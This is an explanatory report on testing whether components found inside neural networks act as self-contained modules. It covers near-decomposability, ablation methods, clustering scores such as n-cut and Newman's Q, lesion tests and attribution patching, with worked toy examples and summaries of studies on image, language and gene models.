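# Modular circuit analysis: testing whether the parts found inside a neural network work as self-contained units

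## What it means for part of a network to be a module

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers using many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are useful. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the resulting inner workings, which no engineer designs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Modular circuit analysis tests whether a given part does one job, whether it does that job largely on its own, and whether researchers can remove, isolate or reuse it as one piece.

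Anyone who explains a network part by part assumes that each part behaves in isolation roughly as it does inside the whole. Similarly, anyone who edits a model by changing one weight matrix to correct one stored fact assumes that the matrix serves that fact and little else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, warn that such edits may disturb other behaviours if many tasks depend on the same matrices.

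Modularity has no agreed definition. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) quotes a remark that compares it to artistic beauty, whose importance no one disputes although "nobody can say exactly what it means". In this report, a *component* is any part produced by a rule for splitting the network (a *decomposition*), whether or not it works as a unit. A *module* is a component that has passed stated tests of doing one job largely independently of the rest of the network. The tests have to be stated because the same component can pass one and fail another.

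### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. The weights are the multipliers in that sum, and they stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the neurons' values for a particular input to the network, so they change from one input to the next.

Most of the language models below are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks contain the neurons and process each token's stream separately. Every head and block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream is the sum of the token's starting values and every output so far and does no processing of its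 own, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

This design makes modules harder to find. Because everything goes into one running sum, any part can affect any later part, even many layers away, so the wiring diagram rules out few interactions. Parts that do stay separate often use different *subspaces*, which are sets of directions in a layer's activations that may each involve many neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can therefore write to subspaces that don't overlap, and never interact.

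Room in the stream is still scarce. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the earlier blocks contain about a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their output. Networks appear to handle this through *superposition*, in which they represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Features can also share the dimensions of the stream in this way. Superposition would explain why so many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several kinds of feature.

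### What researchers take as components

At least six kinds of component are in use:

- Architectural parts are the neurons, heads, MLP blocks and layers that the design already names. They cost nothing to find, but Sharkey and colleagues doubt that they are the natural joints of a network. Neurons and heads are polysemantic, and some evidence suggests that language models spread a single representation over several layers.
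- Clusters of units are groups of neurons that an algorithm puts together because their connections or their activity look alike.
- A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. A much-studied one sits in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and consists of attention heads that identify indirect objects: after "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", the right continuation is "Frodo".
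- Subspaces count as components when a set of directions, and not a set of neurons, carries the job.
- Sparse features are directions that an auxiliary network learns and that are active on few inputs. The auxiliary network may be a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock, or a transcoder, which imitates an MLP block in the same terms.
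- Parameter components are pieces of the network's weights, defined so that all the pieces add up to the original weights. A training procedure searches for pieces of which any one input needs only a few.

None of the decompositions on this list is guaranteed to find the right parts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, finds a set of directions that reconstructs the activations well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish this from showing that no other set would. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the choice of decomposition a core open problem. It also criticises setting "inner" mechanisms against outward behaviour, since researchers need behavioural data to propose a plausible mechanism. In practice, a claim about a module has to name the behaviour the module is for.

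### Near-decomposability

Complete independence is too strict a standard for a part of any large system. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers a more useful one, illustrated by a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

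Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperature.

The formal version is a matrix whose entry r_ij is the rate of heat flow from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The entry is zero if the two share no wall, large if they share a partition inside one room, and small if a room wall separates them. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large entries into square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. Near-decomposability is thus a matter of degree, and the parts depend partly on the choice of ε. In Simon's chemical example, an ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules.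 A much lower ε would count weaker bonds as internal too, merging some of those molecules into larger parts.

Simon was drawn to such systems because they are comprehensible. Someone who studies how two large molecules interact can generally ignore how each nucleus in one affects each nucleus in the other. Simon also raised the possibility that we may be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure. A trained neural network could be one of them.

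The matrix carries over to a transformer, but the two time scales do not carry over neatly, because a transformer processes a token in one pass through its layers. A very small network shows how the matrix applies. It has two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, two hidden units, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and two outputs, y1 = 2·h1 and y2 = 3·h2. Intact, it gives y1 = 2 and y2 = 6. Setting h1 to zero reduces y1 to 0 and leaves y2 at 6. Setting h2 to zero leaves y1 at 2 and reduces y2 to 0. This is a *double dissociation*, in which removing component A harms only task A and removing component B harms only task B.

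Now add a connection of weight 0.1 from h2 to y1, so that y1 = 2·h1 + 0.1·h2.

| Unit set to zero | y1, original | y2, original | y1, with extra connection | y2, with extra connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 6 | 2.2 | 6 |
| h1 | 0 | 6 | 0.2 | 6 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Removing h2 now lowers y1 by about 9%, while removing h1 lowers it by about 91%, so the double dissociation is approximate rather than strict. The weights from hidden units to outputs form a nearly decomposable matrix, with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries no larger than 0.1.

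However, a connection with a small weight can still have a large effect. If x2 were 20, the extra connection would contribute 2 to y1, as much as h1 does. The two halves would then no longer be separate in any useful sense, even though the weights would be the same. Judging whether they are separate therefore requires knowing something about the inputs as well as the weights.

### Splitting "self-contained" into testable properties

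"Self-contained" covers at least six properties. The table shows how each applies to h1 and its task y1 in the network with the extra connection.

| Property | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The behaviour suffers when the component is absent | Without h1, y1 falls from 2.2 to 0.2 |
| Sufficiency (for circuits, *faithfulness*) | The component reproduces the behaviour when the rest is absent | With h1 alone, y1 is 2.0, or 91% of 2.2 |
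| Specificity | Removing the component harms its own task more than other tasks | Without h1, y2 stays at 6 |
| Consistency | Different examples of one task use the same component | For positive inputs, h1 is the main source of y1 unless x2 is at least 20 times x1 |
| Weak interaction | Little passes between the component and the rest | The only link between the two halves has weight 0.1 |
| Reuse | The component does the same job in another task or combination | A new output y3 = 5·h1 can draw on h1 as it stands |

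In a real network these properties need more careful measures. Li and Subramani worked with five language models of up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, from addition to school science questions. Removing any large enough set of parts damages a model somewhat, so they compare each circuit with a control set, which they draw at random from outside the circuit and match to it in size and in types of part:

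necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

A model that scores 80% intact, 70% without the control set and 20% without the circuit would get (70 − 20)/80, or about 0.63. For consistency, they extract a separate circuit for every example of a task, collect the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits, and measure the share of each example's circuit that the collected parts cover. They call this measure "reuse", but it concerns examples of a single task. For specificity, they take the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit and subtract its average loss without the circuits of the other tasks.

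Comparing losses on one task in this way guards against mistaking a fragile task for one that depends on a particular component. If removing component A harms task A and spares task B, task A may just be more fragile. A double dissociation also guards against this mistake, because a merely fragile task would suffer when component B was removed too. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, borrow the double dissociation from neuroscience, where researchers have long used it on patients with damage to different brain regions.

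None of these properties implies the others. A redundant component, for example, can be sufficient without being necessary. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial system of 24 components that includes three redundant pairs. Either member of a pair can maintain the function alone, so removing one has little effect, but removing both destroys the function. A researcher who removed components one at a time would rate all six as unimportant. A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. An output such as y = h1·h2 needs both units, and neither can produce it alone.

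More than one set of parts can be sufficient, and which sets qualify depends on the task and the permitted error. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searches for sufficient subsets of neurons in networks whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. It reports alternative solutions of 148 and 149 neurons that pass only under a looser tolerance. It also reports that changing only the task changes which neurons are required.

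Li and Subramani's measurements show that the remaining properties don't always occur together. With heads and MLP blocks as the units, and one of their two methods for finding circuits, the shared parts covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. Most of these circuits were necessary, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With single neurons as the units, this specificity gap rose to 29.4 points, but median coverage dropped to 3.9%. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks for Boolean logic were consistent but had low necessity, so the same parts can recur across a task's examples without mattering much to the task.

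The coarse circuits may have low specificity because they include parts that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, a model from Meta, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Simon had to loosen his scheme for a similar reason in economics, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. A part could also do exactly one job, such as copying a name from earlier in the text, that a dozen tasks require. It would fail a test of task specificity but still be a good candidate for a module. A test that varies only the task cannot distinguish doing one job from serving one task.

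Saha and colleagues argue that a network whose neurons all serve several purposes may still have modules. Superposition describes how features share neurons, whereas a double dissociation shows whether one computation can fail while another survives. Two independent computations can each involve every neuron and still occupy separate subspaces, as would happen if a rotation mixed h1 and h2 and the output weights undid the mixing. A network with mixed neurons does not necessarily have such subspaces, so their presence has to be tested separately.

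### Three ways to remove a component

Removing a component from a running network means replacing its output with another value. Researchers call this *ablation*. Common replacements are zero, the component's average output over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation), and its output on another input (resample ablation).

The choice of ablation method can change the result even in the two-unit network. Suppose x2 takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and h2 is ablated on an input where x2 = 2. Zero ablation lowers y2 from 6 to 0, and resample ablation with the value from x2 = 3 raises it to 9. Mean ablation leaves y2 at 6, because the average value of h2 is 2, which is also its value on this input. Testing many inputs would reveal the effect of mean ablation, since y2 would stay at 6 even when x2 changed, but on this input alone h2 appears to have no effect.

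Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state. In the example, h2 is never zero. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) observes that a zero may even act as a strong signal when it is unusual for that component. Zeroing one part can also affect others through the shared residual stream. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing an irrelevant part can push the inputs of later, relevant parts outside their normal range. In its experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance, so a circuit may look bigger than it is.

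The argument for mean ablation is that the average is the best general guess at an unknown value. But a unit that outputs −1 and +1 equally often has an average of 0, which it never outputs, so mean ablation can be as unnatural as zero ablation. The average also keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common. If they all follow one sentence template, a component that only registers the template will look unnecessary. Resample ablation inserts a value the component produces on another input, so the result depends on which input is chosen. If the two inputs differ only in a single name, only the information about that name changes.

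The three replacements therefore test different things: whether the behaviour depends on the component's output at all, whether it depends on anything beyond the average output, and whether it depends on what distinguishes this input from another. Joshi and colleagues conclude more generally that ablating a circuit shows an effect only for the chosen ablation and the prompts tested. It does not show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

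Results differ on how much the choice of ablation method matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) remeasured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit under several procedures. Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, and the difference was significant when the researchers ablated whole parts rather than connections. Some procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%, and the score rose with the number of prompts in the average. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied small string-editing tasks and found that zero and mean ablation agreed closely on binary operations but not on unary ones. By contrast, when Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation, the accuracy losses for circuits of heads and MLP blocks correlated at 0.97 with those under zero ablation.

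Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much of the network each test replaces. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and left most of the model running normally. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else, so most of what the circuit receives from the rest of the network is replacement values.

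## Evidence from wiring and shared activity

One way to find candidate components for ablation is to group units that are strongly connected to each other or tend to be active together. Well-separated groups would also be some evidence of modularity, because they would show the weak interaction between parts that Simon described.

### From network to graph

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge connects two nodes and has a number for its strength. The nodes are usually neurons. In convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters at every position, each node is a channel (the output of one filter over the whole image).

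The edges can be computed from the network's weights or from its neurons' activity. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) join two neurons in neighbouring layers by an edge equal to the absolute value of the weight between them, which requires no data. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) try both kinds of edge in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. Their activity-based edge is the squared rank correlation between two neurons' activations over a set of images, so neurons without a direct connection can share an edge. Both kinds of edge ignore sign, so a neuron that excites another gets the same edge as one that suppresses it equally strongly.

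The edge strengths form a matrix like Simon's, and finding clusters means ordering the nodes so that the matrix has his block structure.

### Scoring a division into clusters

Filan and colleagues score a division with the *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, X̄ₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

The k clusters are X₁ to Xₖ, and X̄₁ is the set of all nodes outside X₁. W(X₁, X̄₁) is the total weight of the edges that leave X₁. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of X₁, vol(X₁), is the sum of its nodes' degrees. A low n-cut means little edge weight leaves the clusters. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the share of edge weight that leaves a cluster, averaged over the clusters.

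The two-unit network with the extra connection makes a four-node graph if its inputs are left out. The edges are h1–y1 with strength 2, h2–y2 with strength 3 and h2–y1 with strength 0.1. The degrees are 2 for h1, 2.1 for y1, 3.1 for h2 and 3 for y2. The cluster {h1, y1} therefore has a volume of 4.1, the cluster {h2, y2} has a volume of 6.1, and an edge weight of 0.1 leaves each:

n-cut = 0.1/4.1 + 0.1/6.1 ≈ 0.041

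On average, about 2% of a cluster's edge weight crosses the boundary. Separating the hidden units from the outputs instead would make every edge cross, giving an n-cut of 2, the worst possible score for two clusters. Neither score accounts for the inputs, which can make a weak connection matter as much as a strong one.

The other common score is *Newman's modularity Q*, which Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman developed for networks of all kinds:

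Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²), summed over the clusters c

Here e_c is the share of all edge weight that lies inside cluster c, and a_c is the volume of c as a share of the volume of the whole graph. If the edges joined nodes at random but every node kept its degree, the expected share inside c would be a_c². Q therefore measures how much more edge weight lies inside the clusters than expected by chance. For the same four nodes, the two clusters have e_c values of 0.392 and 0.588 and a_c values of 0.402 and 0.598, so Q is about 0.46. Putting all four nodes into one cluster gives a Q of 0, and no division into two clusters can give a Q above 0.5.

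Trying every division of a real network would take far too long, so researchers use approximations. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering:

1. Compute the matrix L = D⁻¹(D − A), where A holds the edge strengths and D has the nodes' degrees on its diagonal.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every node one number, so each node now has k coordinates.
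3. Group nodes whose coordinates are close, using the standard k-means algorithm.

This works because when a graph has k separate pieces, these eigenvectors are constant on each piece, and adding weak links between the pieces changes them only slightly.

### Random graphs have clusters too

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that an algorithm searching for the best division will find a fairly good one in almost any network. For example, a ring of six nodes with equal edges between neighbours has no natural parts, yet cutting it into two runs of three gives a Q of 0.17. Three different cuts give this same score, so which nodes end up together is arbitrary.

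The same thing happens in neural networks. Twelve equal groups of neurons drawn at random would leave about 11/12, or 92%, of the edge weight crossing between groups. When Filan and colleagues looked for twelve clusters in networks with random starting weights, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4, which corresponds to only 85–87% crossing. These networks had learned nothing. A score therefore means little without a comparison, and different comparisons rule out different explanations:

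| Comparison | What it keeps the same | What a difference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all weights within each layer | The sizes of the weights and the number of zeros | Clusters that any network with such weights would have |
| Shuffle only the non-zero weights | Also which neurons have a connection | Clusters that come only from the pattern of connections |
| Train on random labels that the network cannot learn | The architecture and training procedure | Clusters that training produces without any learning |
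| Draw random groups of the same size from the same layer | The size and position of a group | Damage that removing any such group would do |

### Trained networks against their shuffles

Filan and colleagues trained image classifiers and compared each with 50 copies that had their weights shuffled within layers. The simplest classifiers were MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). They also tested convolutional networks, including a larger one called VGG, trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They used *pruning* on many of the networks, setting weights to zero during the last part of training until 90% were zero. Some networks were also trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, or an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero.

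The table shows some of their n-cuts, converted to the average share of edge weight that leaves a cluster. The last column shows how many networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles.

| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits, no pruning | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruning | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, pruning and dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
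| MLP, digits, pruning and L1 penalty | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruning | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, pruning | 68% | 30% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, pruning and dropout | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

In the ordinary MLPs the effect is consistent but small. About three quarters of the edge weight still crosses between clusters after pruning, so the networks are far from nearly decomposable. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Six larger networks trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the margin could be tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffles.

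The rows where the shuffled networks score better show that a network can have a low n-cut without computing anything useful. With an L1 penalty, shuffling the weights reduced the crossing share from 84% to 23%, probably because a few small groups of neurons lost almost all their links to the rest, which makes a division look very clean. Filan and colleagues found such isolated groups in some networks trained with an L2 penalty, and retrained those networks. The comparison with shuffled networks also depends on the number of clusters. With two clusters instead of twelve, none of 40 pruned MLPs had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions.

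The other controls help explain where the clusters in the MLPs come from. Shuffling only the non-zero weights also raised the n-cuts, so the strengths of the surviving connections matter as well as their pattern. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels could not learn the labels, and they were no more clustered than their shuffles. When Filan and colleagues reduced the set to 3,000 random images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. Clusters therefore appear when a network learns something, even if the task has no obvious sub-tasks to divide among them.

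Some evidence suggests that the clusters follow the structure of a task. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in one image. In one version, both digits were the same and the label was that digit. In the other, the digits could differ and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could usefully process the two halves separately before combining them. In pruned networks, the n-cut was 0.72 below the average shuffle for the sums and 0.11 below it for the matching digits. But a dataset that mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines did not produce the extra clustering they had expected if different regions handled different types of input.

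### Removing the clusters

Strong links within a cluster don't show that the cluster does anything in particular. Hod and colleagues tested this by removing parts of clusters from trained image classifiers. They divided each cluster by layer, set all weights into and out of one piece to zero, and measured the loss of accuracy. They did the same for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

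Each piece gets a percentile p, which is low if few of its random counterparts do as much damage. The researchers combine the n percentiles from a network into a Fisher statistic, −(1/n) Σ log p, which would be about 0.98 by chance. For loss of accuracy, the statistic ranged from 1.10 to 2.54 across all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, so clustering finds more highly important pieces than expected by chance. But the average damage was greater for clusters than for random groups in only 7 of the 20 combinations, which suggests that a typical cluster was often no more important than a random group of neurons.

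The clusters also did not specialise in particular classes of image. Hod and colleagues measured how unevenly each removal affected the classes by subtracting the smallest loss of accuracy on any class from the largest. This difference was smaller on average for clusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations. This is evidence against the idea that one cluster recognises cats and another lorries, though a cluster that detects edges or fur could serve many classes and still do one job.

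To look for jobs of that kind, they generated an image for each cluster that excited all of its neurons as strongly as possible. Such images usually excited clusters more than random groups. This is unsurprising for clusters based on correlated activity, since those neurons were chosen for responding together. The result also held for clusters based only on weights in two large VGG networks, where the average advantage over random groups was roughly 10–20%. This is more informative because it suggests that neurons with strong mutual wiring respond to related things. The method does not identify what a group does, and Hod and colleagues recommend it for picking out groups that deserve closer study.

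### Upstream and downstream similarity

A group of neurons can respond to the same inputs without having the same effect on the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call similarity in what drives two units *upstream* and similarity in what the units affect *downstream*. They compared four basic measures, two of each type. One upstream measure is the covariance of two units' activations, and one downstream measure is the similarity of their effects on the outputs:

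upstream(i, j) = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − mᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − mⱼ)| / (K − 1)

downstream(i, j) = |Σₖ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)| / K

Here xₖ is the k-th of K inputs, hᵢ(xₖ) is the activation of unit i on that input, and mᵢ is the unit's average activation. The derivative ∂yₒ/∂hᵢ is the change in output yₒ per small change in unit i's activation, evaluated at input xₖ. Dividing each score by the geometric mean of the two units' scores with themselves puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

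The upstream and downstream measures can give very different results for the two-unit network. If x2 is always twice x1, h1 and h2 rise and fall together, and their upstream similarity is 1. But h1 acts only on y1 and h2 acts almost entirely on y2, so their downstream similarity is (2 × 0.1 + 0 × 3)/√(4 × 9.01), or about 0.03. The two units would therefore share a cluster under the upstream measure but not under the downstream one.

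The remaining upstream measure compares which input pixels two units are sensitive to. The remaining downstream measure records whether one unit's effect on the network's error depends on the other unit. Each measure is computed with and without rescaling, which makes eight in total. Lange and colleagues applied all eight to 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits and searched each hidden layer for the clusters with the highest Q.

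Upstream measures mostly grouped the units in similar ways, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two types about the same layer of the same network. A description of a layer's clusters is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure used to find them. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in 500 untrained networks, so learning cannot explain that part. Downstream similarity is closer to what a test of modularity needs, because a module performs a function for the rest of the network. But derivatives describe the effect of small changes, which may not predict the effect of removing a whole group of units.

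Dropout raised Q more than any other form of regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to reduce Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that some could replace others that dropout had switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest this may also explain the low n-cuts of the networks Filan and colleagues trained with dropout. If so, some of the clearest results in the table above reflect redundancy more than a division of labour.

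They also question the chance term in Q. Random wiring is a reasonable baseline when edges are connections, but it isn't obvious how similar two units' functions should be by chance.

### Groups of neurons in language models

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) clustered language models' neurons and input texts at the same time. They studied three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 8,400 texts from seven categories such as coding, mathematics, translation and writing.

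Their starting point is a table with a row for each MLP neuron in the model and a column for each text. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation on that text, adjusted so that neurons are comparable. The method divides the neurons into K groups and the texts into K matching groups, and tries to maximise

(average activation within matching groups) × (balance of group sizes)

The balance term is the harmonic mean of the K block sizes, where a block's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Without this term, the best score could come from one huge group and many tiny ones. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the group that gives the best score, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

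The method beat five standard clustering algorithms on its own score. Yu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the average activity of each neuron group. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% using groups from the best of the other algorithms and about 14% for guessing. To name the groups, they asked a language model what the texts that most activated each group had in common. The answers included algorithmic programming and creative writing. When they increased the number of groups, a broad programming group split into narrower ones.

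In the terms used here, these groups are components that no one has yet shown to be modules. The study did not test them by intervention, such as ablation, so it does not show whether removing the programming neurons would damage programming alone, everything, or very little. It also reports no comparison with shuffled activations or random groups of neurons. Such a comparison matters because the method puts every neuron into exactly one of K groups, with K fixed in advance, so it would return K "decoupled" groups from any table of numbers. The classifier shows that the groups' activity carries information about the type of text, but not that each group performs a function.

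### Coherent groups without a mechanism

Biology offers a case where researchers can check coherent-looking groups against independent experiments. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on the gene activity of tens of millions of individual cells. The nodes here are sparse features from each layer's residual stream. The edges come from *pointwise mutual information*:

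PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i) is the share of positions where feature i is active, and P(i, j) is the share where i and j are both active. A PMI of 1 means two features are active together twice as often as they would be if independent. Kendiukhov kept only edges stronger than a random baseline, then used a standard community-finding algorithm.

The result was 141 groups across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12. Many seem to match familiar topics in biology. For example, Geneformer's first layer has groups for the cell cycle, immune signalling, metabolism and protein production.

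The experimental check used transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from real cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time, and recorded which features changed. If the model had learned how a factor controls its targets, the features that changed should represent those targets. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of 100 genes, but the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. Training the autoencoders on more varied tissue raised this to 5 of 48, and none of the original three was among the five.

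The database of known targets is incomplete, so the true figure may be higher. Still, the groups appear to reflect which genes tend to be active together more than which genes control others. PMI could not distinguish the two because it is the same from i to j as from j to i, while regulation has a direction.

The groups' neat labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. In Geneformer, 6 to 12 groups per layer cover at least 96% of the features, so almost any feature will share a group with some that have a known biological meaning. Kendiukhov concedes that this "may be nearly unavoidable". The study compared single edges with a random baseline but reports no such comparison for the groups.

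The groups could still be real units of the model's own computation even if they don't capture how cells work, since a model could have a self-contained part for genes that are active together. Kendiukhov's ablations provide only indirect evidence about this, because they removed single features, and no one removed a whole group. In Geneformer, removing one of 50 well-labelled features typically changed the predictions for genes that matched its label 2.4 times as much as the predictions for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was about 1, but that test used placeholder values instead of real gene activity.

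## Evidence from removing a component

Groups of neurons with similar wiring or activity are only candidates for modules. Removing a component shows what the rest of the network can still do. Researchers often call this a lesion test, because neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged.

### The steps of a lesion test

Li and Subramani's version has six steps:

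1. Pair every example of a task with a corrupted version that differs as little as possible but has a different answer. For a multiple-choice question, for instance, the corrupted version lists the options in another order.
2. Estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the right answer, and keep the top 10% of parts for each example.
3. Collect the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits. They form the task's circuit.
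4. Set the outputs of the task's circuit to zero and measure accuracy on new examples of the task.
5. Do the same with a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of types.
6. Do the same with the circuits of the other tasks.

They used 1,000 examples of each task to find its circuit and another 200 to test it. Steps 4 and 5 give the circuit's necessity, as defined earlier. Steps 4 and 6 give its specificity gap. If Δ(A, S) is the accuracy that task A loses when the set S is missing, then

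specificity gap = Δ(A, own circuit) − average of Δ(A, circuit of B) over the other tasks B

Necessity compares the circuit with a random set, while the specificity gap compares it with the circuits of other tasks, so a circuit can have high necessity and a small specificity gap. Suppose a model that always adds correctly loses 60 points without its addition circuit, 10 without a random set, and an average of 58 without another task's circuit. Necessity is then 0.5, but the specificity gap is only 2 points.

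Comparison with a random set of parts matters most in small models. Late in the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 272 heads and MLP blocks, removing a large circuit for questions about colours reduced accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%. Removing a random set of the same size reduced it to 38–63%, so much of the damage did not depend on which parts were removed.

### Attribution patching

Step 2 could use *activation patching*, which replaces one part's activation with its value on the corrupted input and records how the score of the right answer changes. But this takes a separate run of the model for every part, and Li and Subramani's models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

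score of part i = (activation on corrupted input − activation on original input) × (change in the answer's score per small change in the activation)

The second factor is a derivative, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every part. In the two-unit network, where y1 = 2·h1 + 0.1·h2, suppose the original input is x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and the corrupted input changes x1 to 0. The score of h1 is (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, which is exactly how much y1 would change. The score of h2 is 0 because its activation stays the same, even though h2 contributes 0.2 to y1. Attribution patching therefore finds parts that respond to the difference between the two inputs, but can miss necessary parts whose activations are the same on both.

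The estimate can also fail when the network isn't linear. If an output equals h up to a ceiling of 1, and h is 3 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching reduces the output from 1 to 0. But the derivative at h = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A variant called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the derivative over several points between the two inputs. With five points, at h = 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying this by the change in h, −3, gives a score of −1.2, much closer to the true value of −1.

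Relevance patching (RelP) instead changes the rules of the backward pass so that the total contribution stays the same from one layer to the next. Li and Subramani used both EAP-IG and RelP to find circuits of heads and MLP blocks. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared parts. This was less than the average overlap of 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. Attribution only identifies candidate parts, and removing them is necessary to test whether they matter.

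### Whole parts and single neurons

Li and Subramani tested two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. The table gives averages over models and tasks, except for reuse, which is a median. Reuse is the share of each example's circuit that the task's circuit covers.

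| Parts | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The contrast between consistent whole parts and specific neurons therefore holds under both methods.

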